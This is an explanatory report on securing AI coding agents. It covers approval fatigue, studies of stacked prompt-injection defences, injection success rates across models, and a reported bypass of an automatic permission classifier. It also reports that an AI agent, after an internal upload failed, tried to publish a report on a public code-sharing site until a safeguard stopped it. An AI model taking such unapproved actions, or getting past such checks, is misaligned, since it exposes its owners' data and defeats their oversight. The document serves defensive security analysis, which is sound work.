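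Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a controlled study, a research vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

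The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently push back when questions are less frequent and more meaningful. One clear question before a payment will probably protect an owner more than fifty about routine commands.

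Approval works poorly in some channels, however well the developer designs it. An agent that starts work when an email arrives at night has nobody to ask. In a group chat, the harness has to send the question to someone with authority over the action, who may not be the person who requested it.

### What happens when developers combine defences

Since each safeguard has gaps, developers often combine several. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of 13 defences in 66 configurations, including one with no defence. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, first with fixed attacks and then, for three of the combinations, with attacks tailored to the whole set of defences.

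| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14% to 44%, depending on the set | 1.0 |
| Markers around outside text and a restricted list of tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 0.6 |
| A tool-call checker and a cleaner for tool results | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% | 3.0 |
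| Markers, a tool-call checker and two cleaners | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% | 3.1 |

The four-part defence did slightly better than the light pair against the fixed attacks, but it completed only two of the 40 ordinary tasks, and an agent that completes so few tasks gives an attacker little to redirect. The two did equally well against tailored attacks. With 100 attacks per combination, the gap between 8% and 11% could easily be chance.

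Most of the failures happened because one defence damaged information that another defence or a tool needed. In one task, the software that marked outside text also marked a file's ID, so the agent could no longer find the file. In another combination, a rewriting step changed the exact message the user wanted to send. The researchers attributed 30 of the 38 failed tasks with the four-part defence to such interactions. When they preserved one piece of lost information, a record of where the cleaned text had come from, the agent completed 35% of tasks instead of 5%, and the fixed attacks still failed.

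The researchers also ran CaMeL in this setting. It completed only 30% of the ordinary tasks, compared with the 77% reported earlier with a different model, OpenAI's o3, and used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A developer can't assume that a defence will have the same drawbacks after a change of model.

### Will better models make the limits unnecessary?

The same Anthropic article provides the strongest evidence that they might. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, against agents with a browser and other tools. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which one layer scans tool results for injections and the classifier checks proposed actions. Without those safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly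 all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. An outside check evidently matters more for some models than others. Capability alone doesn't reliably predict which models need one, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness.

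Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the systems it tested. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time. That fits the pattern Nasr and colleagues described. Anthropic had already cautioned that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

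One practical argument for relying more on models is that people switch off restrictions that get in their way. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A good classifier may protect people better than strict rules if they leave the classifier on but disable the rules.

Permissions are also needed when no attacker is involved. In its security guidance for businesses, OpenAI advises that controls on what agents may do "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Anthropic describes such a mistake at its own offices, where Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and auto mode stopped it. Better resistance to injection would not have prevented that attempt, nor would it help a model judge whether a colleague in a group chat is entitled to see the payroll.

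The case for fixed limits is therefore strongest where a single error would be expensive or permanent, as with payments, deletions and publication. Developers can reasonably leave more reversible work to a model's judgement as models improve. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.
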